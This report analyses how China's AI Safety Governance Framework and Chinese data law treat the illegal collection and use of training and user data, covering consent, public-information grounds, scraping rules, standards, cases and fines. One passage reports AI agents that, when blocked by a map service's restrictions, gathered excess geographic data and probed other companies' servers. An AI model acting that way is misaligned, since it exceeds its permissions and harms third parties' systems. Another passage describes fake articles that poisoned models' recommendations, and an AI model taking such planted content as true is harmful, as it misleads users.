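# Illegal collection and use of data as a risk in China's AI Safety Governance Framework

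## What the Framework means by illegal collection and use of data

Illegal collection and use of data (违规收集使用数据) is the risk that organisations break the rules when they collect or use data, whether to train an AI model or to serve its users. It is the first data risk listed in the *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), a guidance document in which China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, classifies the risks of AI and matches them with countermeasures. TC260 has since issued two further versions, in September 2025 and September 2026.

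The entry is one sentence long and is not legally binding. Its practical content comes from Chinese data law and from the rules and standards for generative AI (systems that produce text, images, sound or video). The Chinese word in the Framework's title, 安全, means both "safety" and "security". The Framework covers both, so its list of AI risks includes data protection as well as hallucination and loss of human control.

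### TC260 and the Framework

The National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260) works under the Standardization Administration of China. Jiang's *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (2025) describes it as the country's key body for cybersecurity standardisation. Its AI work is close to that of the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* portrays the Framework's yearly updates as a way for the CAC to keep its influence while it holds back from new binding AI rules.

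Companies also contributed to version 2.0, whose acknowledgments list Alibaba and Huawei alongside universities, research labs and technical bodies close to the government (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Carnegie's analysts thought that such a broad coalition might make the document a basis for later policy.

Version 1.0 divides risks into two classes. "Inherent" risks come from the technology itself, including its models, data and underlying systems, while "application" risks come from how people use it. TC260 classified illegal collection as inherent, although the risk depends on how a company behaves and machine learning does not make it unavoidable.

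### Which texts bind

Chinese rules on data are ranked, and a lower-ranking rule may not contradict a higher-ranking one. The table lists them from highest to lowest rank.

| Rank | Text | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL), in force since November 2021 | Sets the conditions for handling information about an identified or identifiable person |
| Law | Data Security Law (DSL), in force since September 2021 | Covers all data, personal or not |
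| State Council regulation | Network Data Security Management Regulations (Network Data Regulations), in force since January 2025 | Fill in the duties of organisations that handle data over networks |
| Ministry rule | Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services (Interim Measures), in force since August 2023 | Bind those who offer generative AI to the public in China |
| Recommended national standard | GB/T 45654 (2025) | Basic security requirements for generative AI services |
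| Recommended national standard | GB/T 45652 (2025) | Security of the data for pre-training and fine-tuning |
| Guidance | The Framework | Names risks and suggests countermeasures |

Seven government departments, led by the CAC, issued the Interim Measures on 13 July 2023. *机遇与挑战｜生成式人工智能法律合规* (李, 2024) called them China's first regulatory document specifically on generative AI. GB/T 45654 is the *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025) from SAMR (the market regulator) and SAC (the standards administration), and it took effect on 1 November 2025. GB/T 45652 grew out of SAMR and SAC's *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data* (2024), a draft for public comment. The "T" in "GB/T" stands for *tuijian*, "recommended", so a company may decline to follow either standard unless a law, a contract or an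 approval procedure requires it.

The Framework ranks below all of these. The law firm Haynes Boone, in *China Publishes the AI Security Governance Framework*, called version 1.0 "non-binding yet helpful guidance", and no company faces a penalty merely for departing from it. It may still matter in an inspection. In a state television interview that 杭州网 (2026) carried as *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, Wen Yuheng, who teaches AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, said that regulators can measure companies against the Framework. Wen cited no case in which a regulator had done so.

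### One sentence, two settings and two wrongs

In entry 3.1.2(a) of version 1.0, TC260 writes that the risk can arise when training data is collected and when a service interacts with users. It gives two examples, "collecting data without consent" and "improper use of data and personal information", either of which can occur in either setting.

A lawsuit from Shenzhen fits the first kind, collection for an AI system without permission. *守住数据安全底线，推动人工智能有序发展* (陈 and 王, 2026), by two scholars at Nankai University, describes an AI investment platform that sent crawlers past a financial platform's defences, copied datasets of investment strategies on a large scale, and sold its customers "clone trading" built on them. Collection without consent can also happen while a product is in use. According to the same source, a vulnerability platform of China's industry ministry reported in July 2026 that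 several versions of Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code had sent users' region and identity markers to remote servers without their consent.

Data can be used improperly even if it was collected properly. For example, a hospital might scan patients, with their agreement, to treat them, and later give the scans to a developer as training material. Or a chatbot company might keep a conversation so that the user can return to it, then use it to sell advertising.

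The English sentence requires consent for "data" in general and mentions "personal information" only in connection with use. The PIPL makes clear whose consent counts when the data describe a person. The sentence doesn't specify whose consent counts for a company's price tables or trading strategies, but the natural candidate is whoever controls the source. On that reading, the Shenzhen case belongs under the entry even if the crawlers collected no data about individuals.

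The official English title, "illegal collection and use of data", is narrower than the Chinese, which uses 违规 (literally "against the rules") rather than 违法 ("against the law"). The data section of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) uses 违法 for information that a model may output and 违规 for the way a company collects and uses data. The English text of version 1.0 partly keeps the wider sense in its countermeasure, which is for developers and companies to follow "security rules" on collection and use.

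The wider word suits the subject, because someone who gathers training data is subject to several bodies of law at once. *AI 纠纷解决（二）* (叶, 赵 and 陆, 2026) lists the Anti-Unfair Competition Law, the Copyright Law, the PIPL and the Cybersecurity Law. A crawler operator who copies a public platform's data wholesale and uses it to build a substitute for the platform risks losing an unfair-competition case, even if no personal information is involved. The scope of 违规 is less certain. It plainly covers breaches of the Interim Measures, which rank below a law. TC260 has not defined the word, which leaves open whether it also covers breaches of a recommended standard or of a website's terms of use.

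### From the risk to its countermeasures

The Framework's technical measure for this risk, 4.1.2(a), is an instruction to follow the rules. It covers both training data and user interaction data across eight operations: collection, storage, usage, processing, transmission, provision, publication and deletion. The PIPL defines the "processing" of personal information by the same eight operations. TC260 says the purpose is to protect users' rights to control, to be informed and to choose. The measure includes no method that an engineer could apply, such as a filter or a test, and anyone who wants to comply must look up the rules elsewhere.

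Under governance measure 5.3, rule-makers should set clearer requirements on data security and personal information in AI training, labelling, use and output. So in September 2024, TC260 was telling companies to obey rules that it also considered unfinished. The Network Data Regulations and the two national standards on generative AI all came into being in the following year.

Under guideline 6.1(b), developers have a more concrete duty to ensure that "data sources are clear and acquisition methods are compliant". The first part concerns where a dataset came from, and the second how the developer got it. A developer who buys a corpus from a broker under a valid contract, but has no record of where the broker found the texts, has met at most the second part. Under the same paragraph, developers should also handle user data properly when they close down a product.

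The document closes with a table that pairs each risk with countermeasures. For the data risks the pairing runs as follows.

| Data risk in version 1.0 | Paired technical measures |
|---|---|
| Illegal collection and use | 4.1.2(a): follow the rules on data and personal information |
| Improper content and poisoning | 4.1.2(b) to (f): protect intellectual property; exclude sensitive data on weapons; comply with the rules on sensitive personal information and important data; use accurate data from legitimate sources; obey cross-border and export rules |
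| Unregulated annotation | 4.1.2(e): use accurate data from legitimate sources |
| Data leakage | 4.1.2(c) and (d): exclude sensitive data on weapons; comply with the rules on sensitive personal information and important data |

"Sensitive personal information" is information whose leak or misuse could easily harm someone, such as medical or financial records. "Important data" is data that the state guards more strictly for the sake of national security, the economy or the public interest.

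Measure 4.1.2(e) calls for training data from "legitimate sources", which would seem the obvious remedy for illegal collection, but the table pairs it with improper content and poor annotation instead. The measure is probably aimed at data quality, since it also calls for truthful, precise and diverse data. It would be a mistake to infer much from its absence under illegal collection, because the table is only a rough index. Some of its other pairings are loose (excluding weapons data does little to prevent leaks in general), and it leaves out the guidelines for developers, including guideline 6.1(b), which calls for compliant data acquisition.

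### Where the neighbouring risks begin

Illegal collection is about how someone obtained or used data. Improper content and poisoning, entry 3.1.2(b), is about what the data contain. 陈 and 王 recount an example of poisoning from a consumer-rights programme on state television. A marketing firm invented a smart wristband, generated more than ten promotional articles about it and put them online, and within two hours several leading models were recommending the product. Nobody had collected anything without permission; the material was false. (Strictly, those models read the articles in live web searches, whereas version 1.0 speaks only of poisoned training data.)

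Copyright infringement is harder to place. TC260 counts content that infringes intellectual property as improper content, so a pirated novel in a training set falls under 3.1.2(b). But the developer who copied the novel without a licence also did something wrong when collecting it. 叶 and colleagues write that loading and storing a work on a server during training may well infringe the right of reproduction. 陈 and 王 treat bulk scraping of personal information and of copyrighted works as a single abuse at the collection stage, which also departs from the Framework's division. A company that used the pirated novel would do well to check both the entry on illegal collection and 3.1.2(b).

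Leakage, entry 3.1.2(d), can affect properly collected data. Attackers reached the labelling company Mercor, a supplier to leading AI developers, through its supply chain, and four terabytes of training material and user information went up for auction on the dark web. This would still have been a leak if every person in the files had agreed to the collection. The two risks overlap somewhat, since TC260 lists "improper data processing" among the causes of leaks.

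The Framework has a separate entry, 3.2.1(c), for employees who give away their employer's secrets. For example, a civil servant might paste an unpublished policy draft into a public chatbot to have it shortened. The civil servant is at fault, and the chatbot company has only received what a user chose to send. If the company then trains its next model on the draft without permission, its own conduct comes under 3.1.2(a).

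The Framework covers profiling under "information cocoons", entry 3.2.3(a), which concerns services that study people's needs and habits and then feed them more of the same. A news assistant might infer a user's politics from months of questions and show only articles that agree. The harm is the effect on what the user sees and thinks, and it can arise from data the user gave willingly. The matching measure, 4.2.3(b), nevertheless calls for strict steps against the abuse of systems that collect and combine users' inquiries to profile their identity, preferences and mindset. A company that builds such profiles without telling anyone would therefore fall under both information cocoons and illegal collection and use of data.

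### Versions 2.0 and 3.0

TC260 released version 2.0 on 15 September 2025. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a summary from a European standards project in China, the new version kept the overall structure and added a third class of risk for wider effects on society and the environment, such as lost jobs and energy use. It also replaced the guidelines for separate groups with guidelines for each stage of a system's life. Geopolitechs counted more than thirty measures in those guidelines, including checking third-party tools for vulnerabilities before a system goes live, keeping logs while it operates, and advising users not to enter sensitive data.

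Version 2.0 also grades risks on five levels: low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. The grade depends on where people apply the system, how capable it is and how widely they use it. None of these criteria concerns the origin of the data, so two companies could train on the same unlawfully scraped corpus and receive different grades if one builds a diagnostic system for a national hospital network and the other builds a tool for sorting its own invoices. The grade can guide how many safeguards each company should add, but it has no bearing on whether the scraping was lawful.

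Version 3.0 followed on 14 September 2026, at the opening of China's Cybersecurity Week in Jinan, as China Daily reported in *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). Most of the attention went to its new material on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, but the data section also changed. Illegal collection no longer has its own heading. The phrase 违规收集使用数据 now appears in the fifth of seven data risks, "irregular data processing", which also covers leaks of sensitive information from a model's parameters. TC260 kept the two settings but dropped both examples of wrongdoing. Version 3.0 therefore refers only to the breach of rules and no longer mentions missing consent, as version 1.0 did. This is closer to the PIPL, under which consent is one of several lawful grounds.

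Unclear sources of training data also became a separate risk. A developer runs this risk by keeping no record of training data or by taking no effective steps to ensure that the sources are lawful. The list of risks therefore now covers the concern behind guideline 6.1(b), which it did not in 2024. The pirated novel may also fit better under this risk, because the data entries of version 3.0 no longer mention intellectual property.

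Agents' behaviour can also fit more than one category. 陈 and 王 describe a group of agents, running on Tencent's cloud, whose only task was to look up directions to parks. When they met restrictions on the map service Amap, they gathered far more geographic data than the task required and probed other companies' servers. This could count as irregular data processing, or it could fall under version 3.0's entries on models that seize outside resources and agents that exceed their permissions. 央广网 (2026) reported in *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* that Wang Zhiwei, of the CAC's data and technology support centre, acknowledged when version 3.0 was released that compliance requirements still needed strengthening where AI overlaps with data security and personal information protection. Wang's centre had helped draft version 3.0, according to 新华网 (2026) in *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布*.

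## When Chinese law makes collecting or using data unlawful

In China, a company needs one of the legal grounds in the Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL) to collect or use data about a person. For other data, its main duty under the Data Security Law (DSL) is to obtain them by lawful means. The Network Data Regulations add duties for scraping (automated copying from websites).

The PIPL and the DSL have not been amended since the legislature adopted them in 2021. NPC Observer's page *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China* lists the 2021 text as current, and *全国人大常委会2026年度立法工作计划*, the NPC Standing Committee's legislative plan for 2026, includes no revision of either law. According to Legal 500, amendments to the older Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January 2026, strengthening its liability rules and aligning it with the PIPL and the DSL.

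### The PIPL test

Information can be personal without including a name under Article 4 of the PIPL, in DigiChina's *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021). A phone number alone will usually qualify because others can trace it to its owner. Anonymised information is exempt, but under Article 73 information is anonymised only if nobody can identify the person from it and nobody can reverse the process. A company that replaces names with codes and keeps the key has only "de-identified" its data, so the law still applies. Article 3 extends the law to foreign companies that offer products to people in China or analyse their behaviour.

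The company then needs one of the grounds in Article 13:

- the person's consent
- necessity for a contract with the person, or for managing staff under lawful labour rules
- necessity for a duty set by law
- a public health emergency, or an urgent threat to someone's life, health or property
- news reporting and similar work in the public interest, within a reasonable scope
- use, within a reasonable scope, of information that the person made public or that is otherwise lawfully public
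- other circumstances set out in a law or administrative regulation

The realistic legal grounds for using personal information as training data are consent and the ground for public information. A contract may justify processing a customer's address to deliver a parcel, but training a model on the address is not necessary for the delivery.

Consent is valid under Article 14 only if the person gives it voluntarily, explicitly and with full knowledge. Article 17 lists what the company must disclose beforehand, including its identity, its purpose and methods, the kinds of information and how long it will keep them. The company may not refuse service to people who do not consent, unless the service needs the information to work (Article 16). People may withdraw consent later, but this does not make earlier processing unlawful (Article 15).

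A company must also use data only for the stated purpose. Article 6 limits collection to the minimum that purpose requires. Under Article 14, a company must get consent again if it changes the purpose, the method or the kinds of information, so consent given for another purpose does not cover AI training.

Some processing requires separate consent, which a person gives specifically for that act. Article 29 requires it for sensitive personal information, and Article 23 requires it for passing personal information to another organisation that will decide for itself how to use it. Article 31 requires the consent of a parent or guardian for children under 14. Article 28 also allows sensitive information to be processed only for a specific purpose, with real necessity and under strict protection.

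The PIPL is less clear on whether a company needs separate consent to process sensitive information when it relies on a ground other than consent. Article 29 requires separate consent and contains no exception, but Article 13 waives consent under the other grounds. Article 22 of the Network Data Regulations lists separate consent among the rules for processing based on consent, which suggests that a company relying on another ground does not need it. The limits in Article 28 would still apply.

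### Why there is no "legitimate interests" ground

Under the EU's data protection regulation, a company may process personal data without consent if it needs to do so for its own legitimate interests and the person's interests do not outweigh them. The PIPL has no such ground. Ning Yuan, a lecturer at Renmin University, writes in *"个人信息已公开"作为合法处理事由的法理基础和规则适用* (2022) that consent is the rule under the PIPL and the law lists the exceptions. The law does not explain why it omits legitimate interests, but this structure suggests a reason, since a general balancing test would let each company initially judge for itself whether it was exempt. Ning worries that even the exception for public information is too flexible.

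The last item in Article 13 allows new exceptions only if a law or an administrative regulation creates them, so the CAC cannot add one by ministry rule and TC260 cannot add one in a standard. Article 7 of the Interim Measures, in Digital Watch's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, accordingly requires that personal information in training data be used with consent or in another circumstance set by law or administrative regulation.

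### Does the public-information ground cover scraping?

Article 27 allows a company to process a person's public information within a reasonable scope unless the person clearly refuses. The company needs consent if the processing would have a major influence on the person's rights. The CAC restated the reasonable-scope and major-influence limits in August 2026, according to MLex's *Chinese regulator clarifies rules on processing public personal data, flags leak risks* (2026).

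The argument that this covers scraping for AI training has four premises: the information was lawfully public, training is within a reasonable scope, the person has not refused, and training has no major influence on the person's rights. If all four hold, the developer needs no consent.

Much of the web is lawfully public, but not all of it. Ning considers information public if anyone can get it, and considers a disclosure voluntary only if the person concerned made it through an express statement or a separate act. A plumber's number on the plumber's own website qualifies, but a stolen customer list on an open forum does not, however many people can read it. People's Daily's *China strengthens privacy protection as infringement cases revealed* (2026) reported ten police cases in which criminal networks obtained personal data through inducements, hacking and corrupt insiders, then traded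 it. A crawler can't easily distinguish a reposted stolen list from a lawful directory.

The most disputed premise is what counts as reasonable scope. Ning holds that the use must objectively match the purpose of publication, although the user may make a profit. Someone who posts a phone number to sell a bicycle wants to hear from buyers, and training a language model is unrelated to that purpose. Zhang Xinbao, a law professor at Renmin University, proposes in *生成式人工智能训练语料的个人信息保护研究* (2024) that the purpose of publication be read loosely enough to include training. Zhang starts from a policy of encouraging innovation, and Article 27 does not require that reading. Wang Wanqing also favours open use in *机器学习中已公开个人数据的合法利用路径* (2026), but finds the limits of permitted scraping unclear.

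The condition that a person has not refused is easy to meet, because few people know who has scraped their posts. Liu Xiaochun's *已公开个人信息保护和利用的规则建构* (2022) describes the Chinese rule as a right to opt out. That right is of little use to someone who never learns of the collection, so Wang proposes that developers disclose their training data once a product is on the market.

Whether training has a major influence depends on the information and the model. Liu would weigh how the information became public, how sensitive it is and what the company does with it. One film review among billions of pages probably matters little to its author. The influence is greater if a model can assemble someone's scattered posts and supply their home address on request. On Ning's reading, processing that carries a high risk to the person never qualifies for the exemption.

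A ruling in the Beijing Internet Court's *涉人工智能典型案例* (2025), a collection of model AI cases, counts against a broad reading of the public-information ground, although the court's summary does not discuss that ground. A company turned a blogger's published videos into face-swapping templates and offered them to paying users. The court found no breach of the blogger's right to their likeness, because the templates no longer showed the blogger's face. But it held that the company had processed the blogger's facial information without consent, and ordered an apology and compensation. The case involved faces and direct commercial reuse, so it does not settle the law on text. The argument is most plausible for ordinary text that people published about themselves, and weak for faces, medical details and material that others leaked.

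### Data that do not describe a person

Article 32 of the DSL requires anyone who collects data to use "lawful and proper methods" and forbids stealing data or obtaining it by other illegal means (DigiChina, *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China*, 2021). If another law or administrative regulation limits the purpose or scope of collection and use, the collector must stay within those limits.

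Article 21 also sets up a system for grading data by importance and the damage misuse could do. Regional and sectoral authorities draw up catalogues of important data. Core data, a class subject to stricter rules, covers matters such as national security and the lifelines of the economy. Under the Network Data Regulations, companies must identify and declare important data, and the authorities then notify them of the classification or publish it.

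Neither text bans training on important data as such, but a company that handles the data must appoint someone responsible for data security, assess its risks every year and report the results. It normally needs another assessment before giving the data to someone else, and it must pass an official security assessment before sending them abroad. A company that holds personal information on more than 10 million people has some of the same duties, even if none of its data are classed as important.

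### What the Network Data Regulations add for scraping

A crawler can cause harm even if it copies only public pages, for instance by overloading a small website. Article 18 of the *Regulation on Network Data Security Management* (2024, Sabio's translation) therefore requires companies that collect data with automated tools to assess the effect on network services. They may not break into other people's networks or disrupt normal operation. Article 19 requires generative AI providers to strengthen security management of training data and take effective measures against risks. This is a duty of care and does not give providers permission to use particular data.

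Under Article 24, a company must delete or anonymise personal information that its automated collection could not avoid gathering if the information is unnecessary or the person has not given the consent the law requires. The State Council thus accepted that crawlers gather too much, but it did not give companies a right to train on the excess.

If deletion or anonymisation is technically difficult, the company must stop all processing except storage and security. This is harder to do with a trained model than with a folder of web pages, and Article 24 does not mention trained models. If a model has memorised a phone number that its developer cannot remove, the developer would have to stop running the model on a strict reading, though a more lenient regulator might accept a filter that blocks the number in the model's answers.

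Scraping that meets all these conditions can still be unlawful under competition law. As 叶 and colleagues explain, Article 13 of the Anti-Unfair Competition Law, revised in 2025, forbids companies from obtaining or using another business's lawfully held data by improper means, such as bypassing technical protections. In Guiding Case 262, published by the Supreme People's Court, the scraper had built a substitute for the platform without permission from the platform or its users, and it lost the case. In the Shenzhen "clone trading" case, the court awarded 19.5 million yuan.

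### Four cases

A public blog post with a phone number contains personal information, and a developer without the blogger's consent would rely on Article 27 to use it. The text has a fair chance of falling within a reasonable scope, at least on Zhang's reading. The number is harder to justify, since a model can learn language without it and Article 6 limits collection to the minimum. It would be prudent to mask the number before training. If someone else posted the number to harass its owner, Article 27 probably provides no legal ground at all.

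A hospital that wants to give patient records to a developer who will decide how to use them needs the patients' consent to this separately from their consent to treatment. The consent must name the recipient and the purpose. The hospital must also assess the effect on patients in advance (PIPL, Article 55). The PIPL no longer applies if the hospital anonymises the records, but removing names is not enough to do this if an unusual diagnosis and an admission date still identify someone.

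Suppose a chemical plant wants to share sensor logs classed as important data with a developer of maintenance software. The logs describe machines, so personal consent is not at issue. The developer must get them lawfully, for example under a contract with the plant. The plant must assess the risks before sharing them, agree with the developer on the purpose and protective duties, and keep records for at least three years. A developer that took the logs from an unsecured server would probably breach Article 32, even if it kept them safe afterwards.

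On 23 April 2024, the Beijing Internet Court held that copyright in a recording does not include the right to license AI use of the speaker's voice. A voice actor surnamed Yin had made recordings for a media company, which owned the copyright in them. The company passed the audio to a software firm, which used one recording to build a text-to-speech product, and Yin later found the voice in videos on popular apps. According to a case summary from WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, the media company and the software firm had to pay 250,000 yuan. A company that had bought the product in good faith owed an apology but no damages.

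The court applied the Civil Code's protection of a person's voice, not the PIPL. The PIPL would probably lead to the same result, since the audio was used for a new purpose, the AI product, and went to a new recipient. Neither side appealed. The ruling does not make every AI voice unlawful, and Marks & Clerk, an intellectual property firm, reports a later ruling that found no infringement. In Yin's case, it mattered that listeners could recognise the speaker.

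### Penalties

The table gives the main fines for organisations, in yuan.

| Breach | Basic fine | Higher fine |
|---|---|---|
| PIPL, Article 66: unlawful processing of personal information | Up to 1 million, if the company refuses to correct it | Up to 50 million or 5% of annual revenue, in grave cases |
| DSL, Article 45: failure in data security duties | 50,000 to 500,000 | 500,000 to 2 million |
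| DSL, Article 45: breach of core data rules that endangers national interests | 2 million to 10 million | None listed |
| DSL, Article 46: unlawful export of important data | 100,000 to 1 million | 1 million to 10 million |
| Network Data Regulations, Article 55: breach of the rules on scraping, training data or consent | Warning and confiscation of unlawful income | Up to 1 million |
| Network Data Regulations, Article 57: breach of certain duties on important data | 50,000 to 500,000 | 500,000 to 2 million |

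Regulators can also suspend services and fine the managers responsible. In serious cases under the PIPL, those managers can be fined up to 1 million yuan and temporarily banned from senior posts.

The DSL sets no fine for breaching Article 32. Article 51 leaves punishment for illegal acquisition to other laws and regulations, so any penalty depends on whether the collector also broke, say, competition or criminal law. Article 55 of the Network Data Regulations likewise omits the duty to delete or anonymise from its list of punishable breaches. A regulator would have to use another law, most likely the PIPL, whose Article 47 also requires deletion.

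People who suffer harm can sue, and under Article 69 of the PIPL the company must pay compensation unless it proves it was not at fault. Article 70 allows prosecutors to sue on behalf of large groups. MLex's *Chinese tech firm supplying AI training data penalized for personal-data violations* reports that regulators used the PIPL to penalize a company that sold AI training data to outside clients.

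### Can anyone obtain consent at web scale?

Critics argue that a rule built on consent cannot work for models trained on billions of pages, because a developer cannot find everyone the pages mention, let alone explain to each of them what a general-purpose model will do. Shi Min and Yang Haijun, who work for the regulator at Shanghai's internet information office, argue in *大语言模型数据隐私保护的难点与探索* (2024) that large language models create new difficulties for informed consent and for the principle that collection be proper and necessary.

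The public-information ground answers part of the objection, subject to the limits described above, but it doesn't cover private messages or medical files. Anonymisation can take other data outside the PIPL, though it works better on tables than on free text, where a job, a town and an anecdote may identify someone even after their name is removed. *The "Hidden Reefs" of Data Compliance* (2026), from XJTLU, a university in Suzhou, recommends that providers avoid scraping personal information, or get consent if they do scrape it.

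Several scholars want looser rules for training. Zhang would still require consent for information that is not public, but would relax the rules on purpose and notice. Zhang would also let a provider defend itself when someone suffers harm by showing that it had met the regulator's requirements. Lin Tao's *我国AI训练数据生产流通的制约因素与应对策略研究* (2025) proposes "lenient entry, strict exit", an intellectual property exemption, and more detailed rules on personal information.

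Li Mingxuan argues on economic grounds in *论大模型训练数据的合理使用* (2025) that the law should allow fair use of data for training, because rights holders are too numerous and uses too hard to trace for developers to buy every licence. This argument concerns property interests in data. It is weaker for personal information, because someone who wants their medical history kept out of a model is concerned with more than price.

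The State Council could have included a general exception for personal information in the Network Data Regulations but did not. The NPC Standing Committee's 2026 plan lists legislation on the healthy development of AI among projects for research and drafting, with no date for a first reading.

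## What providers must show about their training data

The Interim Measures require a company that offers generative AI to the public in China to train it on lawfully obtained data and be able to prove this to regulators. Two recommended standards, GB/T 45654 and GB/T 45652, describe the records that count as proof and the tests an assessor can run.

### Article 7 and the filing procedure

Providers may use only data and foundation models (general-purpose models that others build on) from lawful sources under Article 7 of the Interim Measures. They must also respect intellectual property and have consent or another legal ground for using any personal information. The Measures do not cover organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A bank that trains a model for its own staff is therefore outside Article 7, but the PIPL still applies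 to any customer records in the training data.

Article 17 also requires a security assessment and a filing with the authorities if a service could shape public opinion or mobilise people. By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed the filing, according to the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The total was 748 at the end of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026).

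Zhu Kai and Lü Pinyi of the law firm Jincheng Tongda write in *企业AI备案了吗？* (2026) that applicants filing a model usually have to explain where it came from, what data they trained it on and how they control its risks. Applications that directly call a model someone else has filed go through a lighter procedure, registration, which mainly covers who runs the application, which model it calls and what safeguards it has. A travel agency that connects a filed model to its booking app would normally register. If it fine-tunes the model on years of customer letters, it may have to file instead and account for the letters as training data. No public rule specifies how much fine-tuning requires a filing.

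Regulators can also ask questions after launch. Under Article 19, providers must explain the "source, scale and type of training data" to inspectors, as translated in DWT's *China's Cyberspace Administration Releases "Interim" Rules Regulating the Use of Generative AI* (2023), a law firm's commentary. They must also explain their labelling rules and algorithms, and provide technical and data support. The English version of the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) in the AGORA database mistakenly has "models" instead of "scale".

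Inspectors must keep trade secrets and personal information confidential, and Article 19 gives the public no right to see the explanations. If no other law punishes a breach, regulators can issue a warning or order a correction. They can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious. The final Measures contain no fine for ignoring a correction order; DWT notes that the drafters removed one.

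### How the recommended standards gain practical force

GB/T 45654 states in its introduction that it supports filing, testing and evaluation. It is meant mainly for services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people, which are the services that must file. Regulators and outside assessors may also use it as a reference. A provider that departs from the standard must convince the regulator in some other way that its data is lawful.

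The drafters built on TC260-003, a technical document that TC260 published in February 2024. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek were among the drafting organisations, so some companies helped write the tests they are subject to. GB/T 45652, also in effect since 1 November 2025, gives more detail on the data themselves. Both providers and third parties can use it to assess a provider's work.

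Both standards distinguish between 应 ("shall") and 宜 ("should"). A provider that wants to conform must meet every "shall" provision, but the "should" provisions are optional.

### Proof for each type of source

GB/T 45654 requires different evidence depending on how the provider got the data. The table covers three types of source. For the fourth, user input, the provider must have a record of the user's authorisation.

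| Source | What the provider needs | What an assessor samples |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source data | Compliance with the licence, or written authorisation | At least 10% of the datasets |
| Self-collected data | Collection records, such as time and source, and no data that others have closed to collection | At least 1,000 items for the records, then 100 of those for closed data |
| Commercial data | A valid contract, the seller's commitments and evidence on source, quality and safety, and a record of the provider's own review | At least 10% of the transaction records |

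An open-source licence states what a dataset's publisher permits, but it can't provide the consent of the people whose photos or posts are in the dataset, so the provider has to check personal information separately. If a dataset contains only links to images and a developer downloads those images, they count as self-collected, and the developer needs collection records for them.

Self-collected data include material that a provider produced or copied from the internet. A provider may not collect pages that a website has closed to crawlers through robots.txt, a file that lists the parts of the site they should avoid, or through other technical restrictions. It also may not collect personal information about people who have refused collection. Crawling itself is still allowed. GB/T 45652 does not contain a rule that developers should avoid crawlers, although Yi Lei and Yang Zhong, law scholars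 at Xiangtan University and Hunan Police Academy, write in *生成式人工智能数据安全风险评估的标准化研究* (2026) that it does.

An open robots.txt file is weak evidence that personal information on a site may be used freely, because the site's operator writes the file. A neighbourhood forum might allow every crawler while its members post each other's phone numbers. A provider that copied the forum could have perfect collection records and still lack a legal ground for using the phone numbers.

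A developer may train on commercial data only if it has a valid contract and the seller provides commitments and supporting evidence about the data's source.

### Source records, deletion and anonymisation

GB/T 45652 requires providers to record the web address of material from websites. For material from another organisation or person, they must record the dataset's name and origin and keep the contract or licence. They must also attach this information to each data sample as metadata. An assessor then draws at least 1,000 samples for each type of source and checks whether they have the metadata.

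Metadata let developers trace a problem back to its source. If a court finds that a website published stolen medical files, a developer who recorded each sample's web address can find everything that came from the site. A developer who merged billions of pages into one unlabelled file would have to search the text itself, and might miss passages that no longer contain the site's name.

Providers must also have a deletion policy and delete people's information at their request within a set time, though the standard doesn't specify how many days. Each deletion needs internal approval first and must be logged. The standard recommends making the deleted data unrecoverable, for example by overwriting it or destroying the storage device.

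All this concerns the dataset, but Yi and Yang point out that a model may retain in its parameters what it learned from data the provider has since deleted. They suggest that assessors check whether providers use machine unlearning, which refers to techniques for removing the influence of particular data from a trained model. GB/T 45654 mentions unlearning only as a remedy for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that cause a model to misbehave.

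GB/T 45652 recommends that providers anonymise or de-identify personal information, but does not require it. Only anonymisation removes the need for a legal ground. When providers de-identify data, they should store whatever could reveal the person's identity separately and restrict access to it. Metadata can make this harder because it can also identify people. For example, if a developer replaces a teacher's name with a code but keeps the web address of the school's staff page beside the text, anyone with access to both can look up the name.

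### The check for personal information

Appendix B of GB/T 45654 describes a method for checking personal information in training data. The method is for reference, so assessors may use another. Assessors who follow it first check the provider's internal rules. They then sample at least 1,000 items, or 10%, from the training data known to contain personal information, and check each one for consent or another legal ground. They do the same for sensitive personal information, but look for separate consent or another legal ground.

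They then draw at least 4,000 items from all the training data, which can reveal personal information that the provider overlooked. Every item with personal information needs consent or another legal ground, and the provider fails if even one such item has neither.

The standard is less strict about "illegal and unhealthy" content, which covers 29 risks, including incitement, pornography, discrimination and breaches of trade secrets. In the following table, a source is a single web domain, supplier or open-source dataset.

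| Check | Sample | Share of bad items allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Content of each source, before and after collection | Random, with no fixed size | Up to 5% |
| Content after filtering, by human reviewers | At least 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | Up to 4% |
| Content after filtering, by software | At least 10% of each type | Up to 2% |
| Personal information without a legal ground | At least 4,000 items from all the data | None |

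The two approaches overlap, because the 29 risks include infringement of personal information rights. Suppose 3% of the posts on a gossip site unlawfully expose someone's private life and the rest are harmless. The site passes the 5% test, so a provider may collect from it. But if one of those posts remains in the training data and appears in the later sample, the provider fails the personal information check.

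A sample of 4,000 items is small compared with a modern training set, and zero tolerance applies only to the items in the sample. If a share *p* of all items is unlawful, the probability that the sample contains none of them is (1 − *p*)^4000. The table shows this report's calculation for a training set of one billion items.

| Unlawful share | Unlawful items in the set | Probability that the sample misses them all |
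|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 million | Practically zero |
| 0.1% | 1 million | About 1.8% |
| 0.01% | 100,000 | About 67% |
| 0.001% | 10,000 | About 96% |

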